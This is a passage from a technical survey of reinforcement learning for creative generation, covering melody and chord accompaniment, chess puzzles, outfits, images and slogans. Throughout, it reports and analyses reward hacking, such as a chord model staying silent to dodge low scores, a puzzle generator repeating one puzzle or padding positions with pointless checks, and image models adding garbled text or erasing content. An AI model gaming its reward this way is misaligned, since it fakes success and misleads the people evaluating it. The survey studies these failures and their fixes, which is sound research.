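A melody that repeats the notes C, D, E and D throughout, one beat each, loses only the 3 points for having a unique highest and lowest note. It stays in key, starts on the home note, never leaps and has three different notes in every bar. Its pitches have correlations of 0, −1 and 0 with themselves at shifts of one, two and three beats, so it avoids the penalty for echoes. It also earns points for repeating a motif, and it isn't penalized for this repetition because the penalty only covers shifts of up to three beats. Jaques and colleagues added the second term to prevent simple melodies like this from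 exploiting the rules.

The rules also barely cover rhythm. A policy can start notes at odd moments without losing points, but the trained network gives such notes a low probability. To test the effect of the rules alone, Jaques and colleagues trained another version without the second term. Its average log p fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.026 per note, or one in 38. They call this essentially random as measured by the network. Choosing uniformly at random among the 38 options would score even lower, because the network gives most of them far less than an equal share. All three versions trained with the second term had higher averages.

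The trained network is an imperfect check on the rules because it is itself biased toward repetition. The rules correct this known bias, and the network supplies patterns from real songs that nobody wrote down as rules. Similarly, in the slide experiments, the starting model supplied everything except layout.

Jaques and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare pairs of melodies from the untuned network and the three tuned versions. They collected 192 ratings. Listeners liked the melodies from all three tuned versions significantly better than those from the untuned network (p < 0.001), and liked those from Q and Ψ better than those from G. The difference between Q and Ψ was not significant.

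The study shows that tuning helped, but not which part of it. Nearly two-thirds of the untuned network's notes were excessively repeated, so the ban on repetition alone might account for most of the wins in the listening comparisons. Listeners didn't rate the version trained only on rules, so the claim that the second term makes melodies more pleasant rests on the researchers' own listening and on the probabilities, which only measure how closely a melody resembles the training songs.

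*MusicRL*, a later paper on making music from text descriptions, argues that such rewards need complex rules, apply only to particular kinds of music, and only partly match human preferences.

### Learned rewards for a live accompanist

The next step was to learn the reward from music instead of writing composition rules. *RL-Duet* (2020) did this for a program that improvises a duet with a person. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, built a larger system that plays chords under a live melody. It has to choose each chord before it knows the melody note the chord will accompany.

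They first trained a network on 38,000 pairs of melodies and chords to continue real accompaniments. When this network played by itself, the melody note belonged to the chord only 37% of the time, compared with 71% in the original songs. Its training had not included recovering from its own wrong guesses, so after a bad start it continued its own progression regardless of the melody. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own output, including its mistakes.

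Two kinds of learned reward model score how well a melody and chords fit together. One turns each part into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, after training on pairs from the same song and on random pairings. The other takes both parts together as input and estimates the probability that they belong to the same song. Neither needs human ratings. The first was more sensitive to wrong chords, and the second did more to align the timing of chords and notes.

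A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a trained model, a teacher that sees the whole melody in advance, rather than to the model the policy started from. This pushes the policy to anticipate what the player will do next.

The learned rewards replaced the rules of harmony, but Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues still wrote three penalties by hand, against ending early, staying silent and holding a chord for more than eight beats. Without these penalties, the model was silent for 28% of the time the melody was playing, compared with 5% with them. Staying silent let the model avoid low rewards for bad guesses. The standard harmony score ignores silent moments, so it would not have exposed this problem.

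Ten musicians compared clips from four systems in 192 pairs. They preferred ReaLchords to the original network and to a version trained only to follow the teacher. But each clip lasted eight seconds, which is too short for a listener to notice whether an accompanist always plays the same thing. The entropy of chord lengths, a measure of their variety, was 2.19 in the songs themselves, 2.21 in the original network's output and 1.35 in ReaLchords' output. ReaLchords mostly held its chords for two or four beats.

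### A discriminator that keeps learning

A year later, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) described this loss of variety as reward hacking. A few simple chords fit many melodies, so a policy can earn a high score for harmony by repeating them. The paper's method, GAPT, adds a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs.

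The discriminator reads a sequence of chords, without the melody, and estimates the probability, D, that the sequence is real. The policy receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D), which is 0.11 if D is 0.1 and 2.30 if D is 0.9. The total reward is the equally weighted sum of this term, the learned score for harmony and timing, and the written penalties.

The discriminator can respond to overuse because it trains on the policy's latest output. Suppose a two-chord pattern makes up 2% of real sequences but 60% of the policy's. An ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of real and generated sequences would give D = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.60) = 0.03, for a reward of 0.03. If the policy cut its use of the pattern to 2%, D would rise to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69. A written penalty for repeating a chord scores the pattern the same however often the policy uses it.

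If the discriminator learns too fast, it recognises everything the policy plays as fake, and the reward no longer indicates which changes would help. GAPT therefore trains the discriminator in two phases. For the first 200 policy updates, it updates the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, it updates the discriminator only if the extra reward has averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates. An individual sequence earns a reward of 1 when D is 0.63, so these later updates happen only when the policy is fooling the discriminator fairly well. The discriminator had 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 over the remaining 800 policy updates.

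The table shows how often the melody note belonged to the chord and gives a variety score, which is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns. The variety scores are comparable only within a column.

| System | Harmony, test melodies | Variety, test melodies | Harmony, live | Variety, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 36.8% | 29.5 | 44.8% | 12.5 |
| ReaLchords, retrained | 48.4% | 21.0 | 46.2% | 9.8 |
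| GAPT without discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GAPT | 49.7% | 26.6 | 46.7% | 11.8 |
| Original songs | 72.7% | 27.9 | – | – |

The two versions of GAPT differ only in the discriminator, so the rise in the variety score from 20.8 to 26.6 is good evidence that the discriminator restores variety. Three training runs of each version gave a similar gap, and so did replacing PPO with GRPO. Harmony rose by only about two percentage points, slightly more than the variation between runs. The variety score isn't an independent measure, because it relies on a network that also supplies part of the reward.

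The live columns come from sessions with 12 experienced musicians, who each tried the original network, ReaLchords and GAPT in varying order without knowing which was which. With each system they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. They rated each system from 1 to 5 on how well the chords matched, how fast it adapted and how much control they felt. GAPT had the highest average on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control (p < 0.05), but not for chord match. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

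The sessions are a better test of monotony than eight-second clips, but they don't isolate the discriminator's effect. GAPT was also trained on three collections of songs, while ReaLchords was trained on one, and GAPT received a bonus for less predictable choices. The musicians didn't play with a version of GAPT that lacked only the discriminator, which would have separated these effects.

Live testing also showed that a simulation had been misleading. In the simulation, a trained program played the melody and adapted to the chords, and the original network matched GAPT on harmony and scored higher on variety. But when people played the melody, the original network had the lowest harmony score of the three systems.

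### Closeness to a model or likeness to songs

RL Tuner rewards each note's log probability under the original network, which is only one of the two terms in a KL penalty. Suppose the network gives one note a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Always playing the first earns an average log probability of −0.51, while playing each as often as the network would earns −0.67, so this reward favours always playing the most likely note. A KL penalty, by contrast, is zero if the policy matches the network's proportions and 0.51 if it always plays the first note. This may explain why Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues got only one repeated chord when they used a trained model's probability as the main reward, even with their written penalties.

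A full KL penalty discourages overuse, as a discriminator does, but measures it against a model instead of real songs, so the policy also learns that model's faults. Penalizing departures from the original accompanist also discourages the policy from learning to follow the melody, so ReaLchords used the teacher instead. Even the teacher's chord lengths were less varied than those in the songs, with an entropy of 1.90. Training the policy only to match the teacher lowered its chord-length entropy to 1.80, and adding the learned rewards lowered it to 1.35.

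Wu, Brade and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is insufficient to prevent reward hacking in their setting, but they set its weight to 0.001 and report no tests of other weights. In the two-chord example, if the reference model used the pattern as often as real songs do, each use would add log(0.60/0.02) = 3.4 to the KL term. At a weight of 0.001, this deducts only 0.0034 from the reward, whereas the discriminator's reward is 0.66 lower than for a pattern used as often as in real songs. ReaLchords had a heavier penalty relative to its learned rewards and still lost variety, which supports their conclusion, but a fair comparison would try several weights for both the KL penalty and the discriminator. For slides, the KL penalty did seem to protect variety, since the model fell back on a few safe templates when Pan and colleagues removed it.

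With a discriminator, the policy can move away from a poor starting model as long as its output resembles real music. The discriminator requires a collection of good examples throughout training and a schedule that keeps it from distinguishing generated music from real music too easily. Doubling its weight lowered harmony from 49.7% to 45.6% without increasing variety, because the policy was optimised more for realism and less for fitting the melody. Giving the discriminator the melody as well lowered variety to 23.5, possibly because it memorised particular training pairs. Both restraints also favour music like the training songs, so neither rewards a good progression that no songwriter has used.

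GAPT still needs written rules. When Wu, Brade and colleagues removed all four of its penalties, the policy exploited the remaining rewards with sequences that broke the format for writing chords, even with the discriminator still running. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought back usable chords, with a harmony score of 48.8% and a variety score of 25.1, both slightly below the full version. Doubling the weight of all the penalties also lowered both scores, perhaps because the policy avoided good chords that broke a rule.

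## Chess puzzles: scoring surprise with a chess engine

In a chess puzzle, the solver looks at a position and tries to find the best move. Solvers expect one right answer, which a program can check for. They also want the answer to be surprising, which is harder to define. If the opponent has just taken a queen and the only good move is to take one back, the answer is unique but too obvious to be satisfying.

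In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote a reward for both uniqueness and surprise. It relies on Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player. Stockfish reliably tests uniqueness but gives only a rough proxy for surprise.

### Only one good move

Stockfish estimates the chances of winning after each possible move. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), which reuses the test, puts these chances on a scale from −1 to 1. The solution counts as unique if the best move scores at least 0.5 more than the second best. A position whose top two moves score 0.9 and 0.6 fails, and one whose top two score 0.9 and 0.1 passes. A position also passes if the best move saves a draw (0) and every other move loses (−0.9).

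When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate within 15 moves, only one move may lead to checkmate at each of the solver's turns. In other positions, only the first move has to be unique. The 0.5 is a matter of judgement, since the chess website Lichess uses 0.7 for its own puzzles.

### A sacrifice at low and high depth

Feng and colleagues measure surprise by comparing a short engine search, which stands in for a player's first impression, with a long one, which stands in for the truth. An engine's search depth is roughly the number of half-moves (moves by one side) it looks ahead.

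In one generated puzzle, White has a queen, two rooks, a bishop and a pawn against a queen, two rooks and five pawns. By the usual values (pawn 1, bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), White is one point behind. White's rooks stand next to each other on f6 and f7, close to Black's king. White wins by moving the f6 rook to g6 with check, which leaves both rooks unprotected. Black captures one, White quietly moves the queen to the corner square a1, and Black captures the other.

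After these four half-moves, White is 11 points behind. But White's queen then gives check on f6, Black's king retreats, and White's bishop moves to h6, threatening checkmate on g7. Black can delay checkmate but can't stop it. In the main line, it comes on the ninth half-move, so a search that counted pieces and stopped after four half-moves would reject the sacrifice.

The estimates below are made up to show how the score works.

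| Depth | Rook sacrifice | Best other move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| 8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 12 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 16 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| 50 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Feng and colleagues considered several ways to turn such a series into one number. The simplest is the gap between the first and last estimates for the solution, here 1.8. Another adds up the remaining error over the whole search. A third is the critical point, which is the depth at which the estimate comes close to its final value (16 in the table) or at which the engine first ranks the solution above every other move (12). They chose the last of these, and *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* writes out the resulting score:

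surprise = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × m/9

Here d is the critical depth, up to 50, and m is the value of any piece that the first move captures. A position passes if it scores at least 0.1. The rook sacrifice captures nothing, so it scores 0.8 × 12/50 = 0.19 and passes. Its lead over the next best move is 1.1, so the solution is also unique.

The threshold is low. A first move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish finds it at depth 7 or later, and one that captures a queen passes at depth 13 or later. Captures incur a deduction because players look at them first.

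### Fitting the score to people's examples

Feng and colleagues chose the weights using 84 positions, of which human players found 39 surprising and 45 not. They tried weights in steps of 0.1 and kept those that best ranked the surprising positions above the others, as measured by average precision. For example, if a score ranks four positions and the first and third are surprising, the share of surprising positions is 1/1 down to the first surprising one and 2/3 down to the second. Average precision is the mean of these shares, 0.83.

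On 41 further positions, the chosen score reached 0.74, where a random order would get about 0.5. Critical depth alone also reached 0.74, so the deduction for captures made no measurable difference. Adding up the error over all depths gave only 0.32. The 0.74 may be slightly too high, because Feng and colleagues used the same 41 positions to choose between versions of the score.

They also found that, across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with a puzzle's difficulty rating and 0.02 with its popularity. The score is therefore related to difficulty, but Lichess users don't noticeably prefer puzzles that take an engine longer to solve.

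### Training the generator

The generator is a 200-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned from 4.4 million Lichess puzzles, which software had extracted from games between people, and it generates a position one symbol at a time in a standard chess notation. Before reinforcement learning, it generated a million positions, of which 99% were legal but only 0.22% passed both tests.

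Feng and colleagues then trained it with a version of PPO without a critic. A position earns 1 if it passes both tests, 0 if it is legal but fails one, and −2 if it is illegal. This reward is sparse, because a half-filled board has no solution to score. To give the policy more successes to learn from, they added 16 puzzles from a store of earlier successes to each update. The store began with 100,000 qualifying Lichess puzzles. A network that started from random weights never produced a valid board, so it had no valid output to improve on.

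### How the policy exploited the reward

The reward didn't depend on variety, so the policy could score well by repeating one good puzzle. Feng and colleagues had included an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being less predictable. With a small bonus, the average reward climbed towards 1 after several hundred steps while the policy wrote nearly the same puzzle every time. Later its output broke down into illegal positions. With a larger bonus, the policy stopped repeating itself but crowded the board with pieces, and its average reward never rose above 0.

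They replaced this approach with three filters, and a qualifying puzzle now earned its point only if it passed them all:

- While writing the position, the policy's average uncertainty about the next symbol had to exceed a threshold. Unlike the bonus, this filter paid nothing for extra disorder above that level.
- The position had to differ by at least six single-character edits from other recent successes, which is roughly six changed pieces.
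- The first move of the solution had to differ from theirs.

The first filter alone only slowed the collapse. Adding the second made training stable, but the policy learned to rearrange irrelevant pieces around the same winning idea. The third filter targeted this trick, and training with all three stayed stable for 5,000 steps.

These filters are written rules, but they compare each puzzle with the policy's earlier output, so a puzzle stops earning reward once the policy has produced it. The discriminator for live accompaniment had a similar effect, using a trained network. The policy has to keep changing to find new puzzles. When Feng and colleagues froze the policy and kept the filters, the number of new puzzles fell almost to zero.

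The filters still measure variety by surface features. Flipping the rook puzzle from left to right moves the sacrifice from g6 to b6, and the board and solution filters would accept the result as new, even though a solver would immediately recognise it as the same puzzle.

The policy also added extra pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. Promotion makes these positions legal, but they are rare in real games. Such positions made up more than 30% of the policy's output until Feng and colleagues set their reward to zero, which cut the share to about 5%. A KL penalty against the original generator helped too. With one setting of the entropy bonus, the policy drifted into disorder with a KL weight of 0.01 but not with 0.03.

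Critical depth has a weakness that no filter addressed. Stockfish may take a long time to find a move because the move looks bad, or because the position contains too much to calculate. The policy learned to produce positions of the second kind, for instance ones where the losing side can give pointless checks. Three such checks delay checkmate by six half-moves. If the critical depth also rises by six, the score increases by 0.096, which is nearly enough to pass the test on its own, although the solution is no more surprising.

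### The pass rate before and after

The table shows the share of positions that passed each test.

| Source | Unique | Surprising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lichess games | 4.3% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Lichess puzzles | 95.3% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 23.4% | 0.9% | 0.22% |
| Generator after reinforcement learning | About 20% | Not stated | 2.5% |

The pass rate rose more than tenfold and slightly exceeded that of the Lichess puzzles, whose positions come from human play. All of this gain came from surprise. Among positions with a unique solution, the share that were also surprising rose from about 1% to about 12%, compared with 2% for Lichess. Uniqueness did not improve, although Stockfish can test it far more reliably than surprise. If the policy had matched Lichess on uniqueness and kept the same share of surprising positions, its pass rate would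 have been nearly five times higher. Evidently, qualities that a program can verify are not always easy for a policy to learn.

### What chess experts thought

The pass rate uses the same tests the policy was trained on, so Feng and colleagues also asked eight strong players to rate 40 puzzles, shown in random order, from 0 to 3. Ten puzzles came from each of four sources, and every puzzle had to pass both tests. Each source had the same mix of seven themes, such as sacrifices.

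A program took a million puzzles each from Lichess and the trained generator and picked those with the highest surprise scores for each theme. The third source was a booklet of generated puzzles that experienced players had selected by hand, and the fourth was chess books.

| Source | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess | 2.53 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
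| Trained generator, picked by program | 2.28 | 2.59 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Booklet, picked by people | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the same program selected both sets. The generator's puzzles scored 0.40 higher for creativity and 0.47 higher for fun, so training improved more than the formula's own number. They were also the least realistic of the four sets, despite the KL penalty and the limit on pieces. (The paper's text ranks them above Lichess for realism, but its ratings show the reverse.)

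Feng and colleagues say in their summary that experts found their puzzles more creative, enjoyable and surprising than those in books. This claim holds only for the puzzles in their booklet, which led by less than 0.1 on creativity and surprise. With ten puzzles per source, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The books were also at a disadvantage because their puzzles had to pass Stockfish's checks and match themes that the other sources could supply. This excluded famous compositions that have two solutions or that Stockfish solves at once.

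*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate review in which three well-known authorities, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, praised the booklet's originality and beauty. Their opinion carries weight, but they saw only the selected puzzles. Avni and Levitt had also written two of the books from which the researchers took their ideas of beauty, so both were likely to approve of puzzles chosen to fit those ideas.

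### From millions of puzzles to a booklet

For the booklet, Feng and colleagues generated about four million positions with several methods and first sorted them by reward alone. Players at Google enjoyed the top positions but found them less creative than puzzles in books. Some of these positions required brute calculation, and others had very long checkmates or long series of exchanges.

The researchers then wrote programs to detect 43 themes, 24 of them from chess books and the rest from Lichess. One theme is underpromotion, where a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a piece weaker than a queen. Players of about master strength reviewed the 50 highest-scoring puzzles for each theme and picked a few.

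The detectors could recognise a pattern but not judge whether it mattered. In an attacking withdrawal, for example, a piece retreats to strengthen an attack. The first detector for this theme flagged a rook that retreated only to prevent checkmate, and a repaired version flagged a bishop that was only escaping capture. The final version still accepted a knight's retreat that had little to do with the solution, and Feng and colleagues found no way to define how central a theme is. Experts also disagree about some themes, such as a king's walk across the board, which some find brilliant and others find tedious to calculate.

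The booklet's puzzles were rated 0.60 higher for fun and 0.38 higher for creativity than the puzzles picked by a program, but only 0.14 higher for surprise. Human selection seems to have helped most with fun and creativity, which the formula measured least. This is only an indication, because the booklet also drew on other generators.

The formula can also reject beautiful puzzles. In one puzzle from the booklet, Black gives up the queen, promotes a pawn to a knight and delivers checkmate with a rook, all in five half-moves. If Stockfish found the first move at depth 5 or 6, the score would be below 0.1 and the puzzle would earn no reward. The formula similarly rejected three classic checkmate patterns. None of their examples in the Lichess data that Feng and colleagues examined scored high enough, and the trained generator never produced these patterns.

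Critical depth is still a good proxy for this job. It raised the share of promising puzzles from one in 450 to one in 40, and the experts noticed the improvement. It didn't have to be accurate for most of the 50 puzzles it selected for each theme, because people decided which of them were elegant, natural and fun to solve.

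## Outfits, images and stories: learning the reward from judgements

For the chess booklet, people supplied the judgements missing from the formula, but only after training had finished. A learned reward model brings such judgements into training. Le and Song proposed one to fix their slide editor, and three other students in the same 2026 Stanford class built one for choosing clothes.

### An outfit scored by a copy of a judge

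Their program starts with one item, such as a jacket, and adds four more from 50 candidates, one at a time. It receives the reward when the outfit is complete. The students chose four qualities to score: colour harmony, whether the pieces share a style, visual coherence and overall impression. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that reads images, rated outfits on all four. The students also rated 30 outfits, and Gemini's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the human ratings.

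To avoid asking Gemini about every outfit during training, the students collected its ratings of 1,000 outfits and trained a small network, the reward model, to predict them and supply the score. They had decided in advance to go ahead only if each of the model's four predictions had a correlation above 0.40 with Gemini's ratings on outfits held back from its training. Coherence (0.373) and overall impression (0.359) fell short, but the students went ahead anyway. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to Gemini's, the learned score's correlation with people's ratings on these two qualities can be estimated at only about 0.2, which is the 0.55 correlation between Gemini's ratings and people's multiplied by about 0.37.

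For comparison, the students trained a second policy on a simple compatibility reward, the share of chosen items that appear with the first item in a dataset of fashion scenes. At its best, the first policy reached an average learned score of 0.190, compared with 0.031 for the second. On 100 test outfits, the first policy's choices had the higher learned score 76% of the time. Gemini, whose judgements the reward model was meant to copy, judged them better 48% of the time. Ties don't count as wins, so the first policy may have lost fewer than 52 comparisons, and its average rating from Gemini was slightly higher than the second's. But with only one training run for each reward, the students rightly don't claim a difference.

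| How the outfit was chosen | Gemini's average rating |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour to the items so far | 3.88 |
| Four nearest neighbours of the first item | 3.74 |
| Policy trained on the learned score | 3.33 |
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 3.17 |
| Policy trained on compatibility | 3.17 |
| Random choice | 3.03 |

Each average has a margin of error of about 0.5.

Part of the gap between the two scores probably comes from the reward model's input. CLIP, a network that represents pictures as lists of numbers, gives similar pictures similar lists. The reward model receives only the average of the five items' lists. If a list contained only brightness, a white jacket with black trousers would have the same average as two grey pieces. The students had also built each of the 1,000 outfits used to train the reward model from an item and its nearest neighbours, which made the outfits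 unusually uniform. A policy that chose more contrasting pieces would have produced outfits unlike those in the training data.

Training needed scores for 200 × 16 × 4 = 12,800 outfits. Having Gemini rate each one would have removed the copy's errors but required about 13 times as many ratings. Gemini's judgements would still have differed from people's in some cases, and direct judges have other weaknesses, such as the many tied scores that GPT-5-mini gave to slides.

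### The choice of candidates

The highest-rated method that the students tested on all 100 outfits used no reinforcement learning. At each step, it picked the candidate whose CLIP numbers were closest to the average for the items chosen so far. This rule did well because the 50 candidates were the first item's nearest neighbours and already looked much alike. A jacket's nearest neighbours probably include many other jackets. By the students' measure, 98% of the rule's outfits consisted of nearly identical-looking pieces. Gemini rated these outfits highly, which also raises doubts about it as a judge of outfits.

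On average, the candidates included only 12% of the items that human annotators had paired with the first item. Widening the pool to 200 neighbours raised this to 21%. The policy could not have chosen the other items, whatever the reward.

In a later test, the students added the human-paired items to the pool. The nearest-neighbour rule then picked an average of 0.09 of them per outfit, out of a possible four. The policy trained on the learned score picked 1.70, and the one trained on compatibility picked 1.83. Reinforcement learning looks much better here, but the compatibility reward directly favours such pairings. Both policies had also learned from human pairings before reinforcement learning began, so it is unclear how much either reward contributed.

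### Over-optimised pictures

Researchers have been training policies to maximise a learned score for longer in image generation. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. In 2023, a method called DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) treated each step as an action and rewarded the finished picture.

One of DDPO's rewards came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network trained to predict how beautiful people will find a picture. According to AIhub's *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2023), the policy trained on this reward tended to draw animals as minimalist black-and-white line drawings, a style the predictor scored highly but nobody had asked for. The Decoder's *New method improves Stable Diffusion without training data* reports a worse problem in which the model eventually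 raised its reward by destroying all meaningful content. This happened in all four of DDPO's tasks, including two that rewarded smaller or larger image files. A program can measure file size exactly, so this collapse can happen without a learned score if a meaningless picture can satisfy the reward.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on one reward at a time and compared the results. HPS, a network trained on people's choices between images, led to vivid, oversaturated colours. An object detector that checked for the requested objects led to plain scenes centred on them. Under every reward, the pictures also had structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly.

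To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had such a fault and one that didn't. HPS scored the image without the fault higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. The LAION predictor did so in only 42%, so it usually scored the faulty image higher. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because a distorted racket is still recognisable as a racket.

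Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is a second learned score that targets this weakness. It prompts an existing vision model to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic faults, and uses the probability of the answer "no" as the score. A program repeatedly rewrote the question to make the answers fit about 200 labelled images. The resulting version scored the picture without such faults higher in 80% of pairs. The next table gives ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o after Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of Janus-Pro with ArtifactReward.

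| Model and reward | Fits the request | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Small model, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Small model, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Large model before training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Large model, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Large model, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

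Training on HPS alone improved the small model on all three ratings, despite the faults. It made the large model's pictures prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the request. If we accept GPT-4o's ratings in place of people's, only the large model comes close to reward hacking. The same score can evidently help a weak model and harm a better one, because the weak model still has many faults that the score can detect.

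### Five million votes

A scorer trained on more judgements might have fewer blind spots. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Several of them work for Arena, a company that collects votes from people who compare pictures by two models without knowing which model made which. They trained a 27-billion-parameter scorer on about 5 million such votes. When they optimised the image generator FLUX.2-dev for this score alone, the score kept rising, but the actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. Optimising for PickScore, an older public scorer, had the same effect.

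They therefore combined the learned score with checklists. A language model turned each of 10,000 training prompts into roughly 18 questions about the picture, and a vision model answered them during training. For prompts that leave little creative freedom, further questions checked for unwanted additions.

The policy had found at least two ways to exploit the scorers. It added unrequested garbled text, and it made pictures look like photographs even when the prompt specified a cartoon. Ban and colleagues wrote a detector for each known exploit. When a detector finds an exploit, a picture's preference score, measured relative to the average, drops to 0 if it was positive and stays the same if it was negative, so +1.2 becomes 0 and −0.5 stays at −0.5. A picture without exploits keeps its score but gets no bonus, so the policy can't gain points just by passing the detectors' checks.

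In blind votes by Arena's users, the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 69 Elo points above the original, which means it would win about 60% of direct comparisons. For Ideogram-4, a stronger model, the gain was about 20 points, not much more than the margin of error. This is good evidence that a learned score can improve pictures in ways that people notice, at least when other checks restrain it. However, the training votes and the test both came from Arena, so the gain may be smaller among people with different tastes.

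### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

The detectors catch only exploits that somebody has already noticed. A KL penalty can limit exploits nobody has noticed, but it also limits real improvements in the pictures. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable.

GARDO compares the training reward with two other learned scores, the LAION predictor and ImageReward, which aren't part of the reward. Suppose the reward is for accurate lettering, and one picture beats 95% of its batch on lettering but only 30% on the first comparison score and 20% on the second. Its suspicion score is 0.95 minus the average of 0.30 and 0.20, or 0.70. A picture that beats 80% of the batch on lettering, 75% on one comparison score and 85% on the other has a suspicion score of 0. At the start of training, GARDO applies the KL penalty to the 10% of pictures with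 the highest suspicion scores.

GARDO also replaces the penalty's reference model with a recent copy of the policy whenever the policy has drifted too far, and at least every 100 updates. Otherwise the penalty would increasingly pull the policy back towards its old mistakes. Finally, GARDO multiplies each above-average picture's advantage by its distance from the most similar picture in its group. A near copy at a distance of 0.02 gets a tenth of the weight of a picture at 0.20. GARDO doesn't adjust below-average pictures this way, so a bad picture can't gain from being unusual.

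The main experiments used hand-written rewards rather than learned ones. In the table, the reward is GenEval, a test that uses a detector to check the number, position and colour of objects. Training did not use HPSv3, a newer version of HPS.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
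| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unrestrained training and avoided about 85% of the loss in HPSv3. The ordinary KL penalty preserved HPSv3 better, but that policy had made much less progress on GenEval. Because hacking gets worse as optimisation continues, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares methods at the same reward level. In the table, only GARDO and the unrestrained version can be compared this way. In the lettering experiment, GARDO's HPSv3 score still fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400.

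He and colleagues measure quality with other learned scores and report no human ratings. They list the LAION predictor and ImageReward among the "unseen" measures, although GARDO used both to decide which pictures to penalise. They optimised a learned preference score only in an additional experiment with another generator. In that experiment, ordinary GRPO and GARDO both clearly improved the pictures, but GRPO added unnecessary details. The evidence for GARDO is therefore stronger with rewards that have a narrow, checkable aim than with rewards meant to capture beauty.

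The choice of algorithm can also affect the results, even when the reward is the same. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people compared pictures from three methods, all trained with PickScore as the reward, without knowing which method made which picture. They preferred the paper's method 51.4% of the time and the other two 29.4% and 19.2% of the time. The panel was small and saw pictures for only 30 prompts.

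A learned score can also be used as a dense reward. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a review of more than 200 papers, Liu, He and Li (2026) explain that the usual method gives every denoising step the same credit for the finished picture. DenseGRPO, one of the methods they describe, predicts the finished picture at each step and uses the change in its predicted score as the reward, much as the level generators were rewarded for each edit. The policy learns more about which steps helped, but it still isn't penalised for faults the scorer overlooks. DenseGRPO raised PickScore from 22.5 to 23.1, but that isn't enough to tell whether the pictures improved.

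### A slogan that breaks the rules

Creative writing requests often include instructions that a program or a model can check. *RLMR*, a paper by Liao, Zhang and colleagues at the 2026 AAAI conference, combines such checks with a learned score for writing quality. Its example is a request for an extreme sports equipment slogan that starts with the letter X and has at most 15 words. One answer begins "Xtreme gear for fearless souls" and has 13 words, while the other begins with "eXperience" and has 16. The first scores 8.9 for writing quality and the second 9.0, so training on this score alone would favour the second, even though it breaks both rules.

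A fixed deduction can fail too. Suppose three answers score 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks a rule. With a deduction of 1, the scores become 8, 7 and 3, which average 6. The second answer is still above average, so GRPO makes it more likely.

RLMR calculates a new deduction for every group, large enough to put each rule-breaking answer below the group's average:

δ = (n × v + n × γ − S)/(n − k)

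Here n is the number of answers, k the number that break a rule, v the highest score among those k, S the sum of all the scores, and γ how far below the average a rule-breaking answer must score. In the example, with γ = 1, the deduction is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, and their average is 5, so the second answer is exactly 1 below average. For the two slogans, with the paper's usual γ of 0.5, a deduction of 1.1 is enough.

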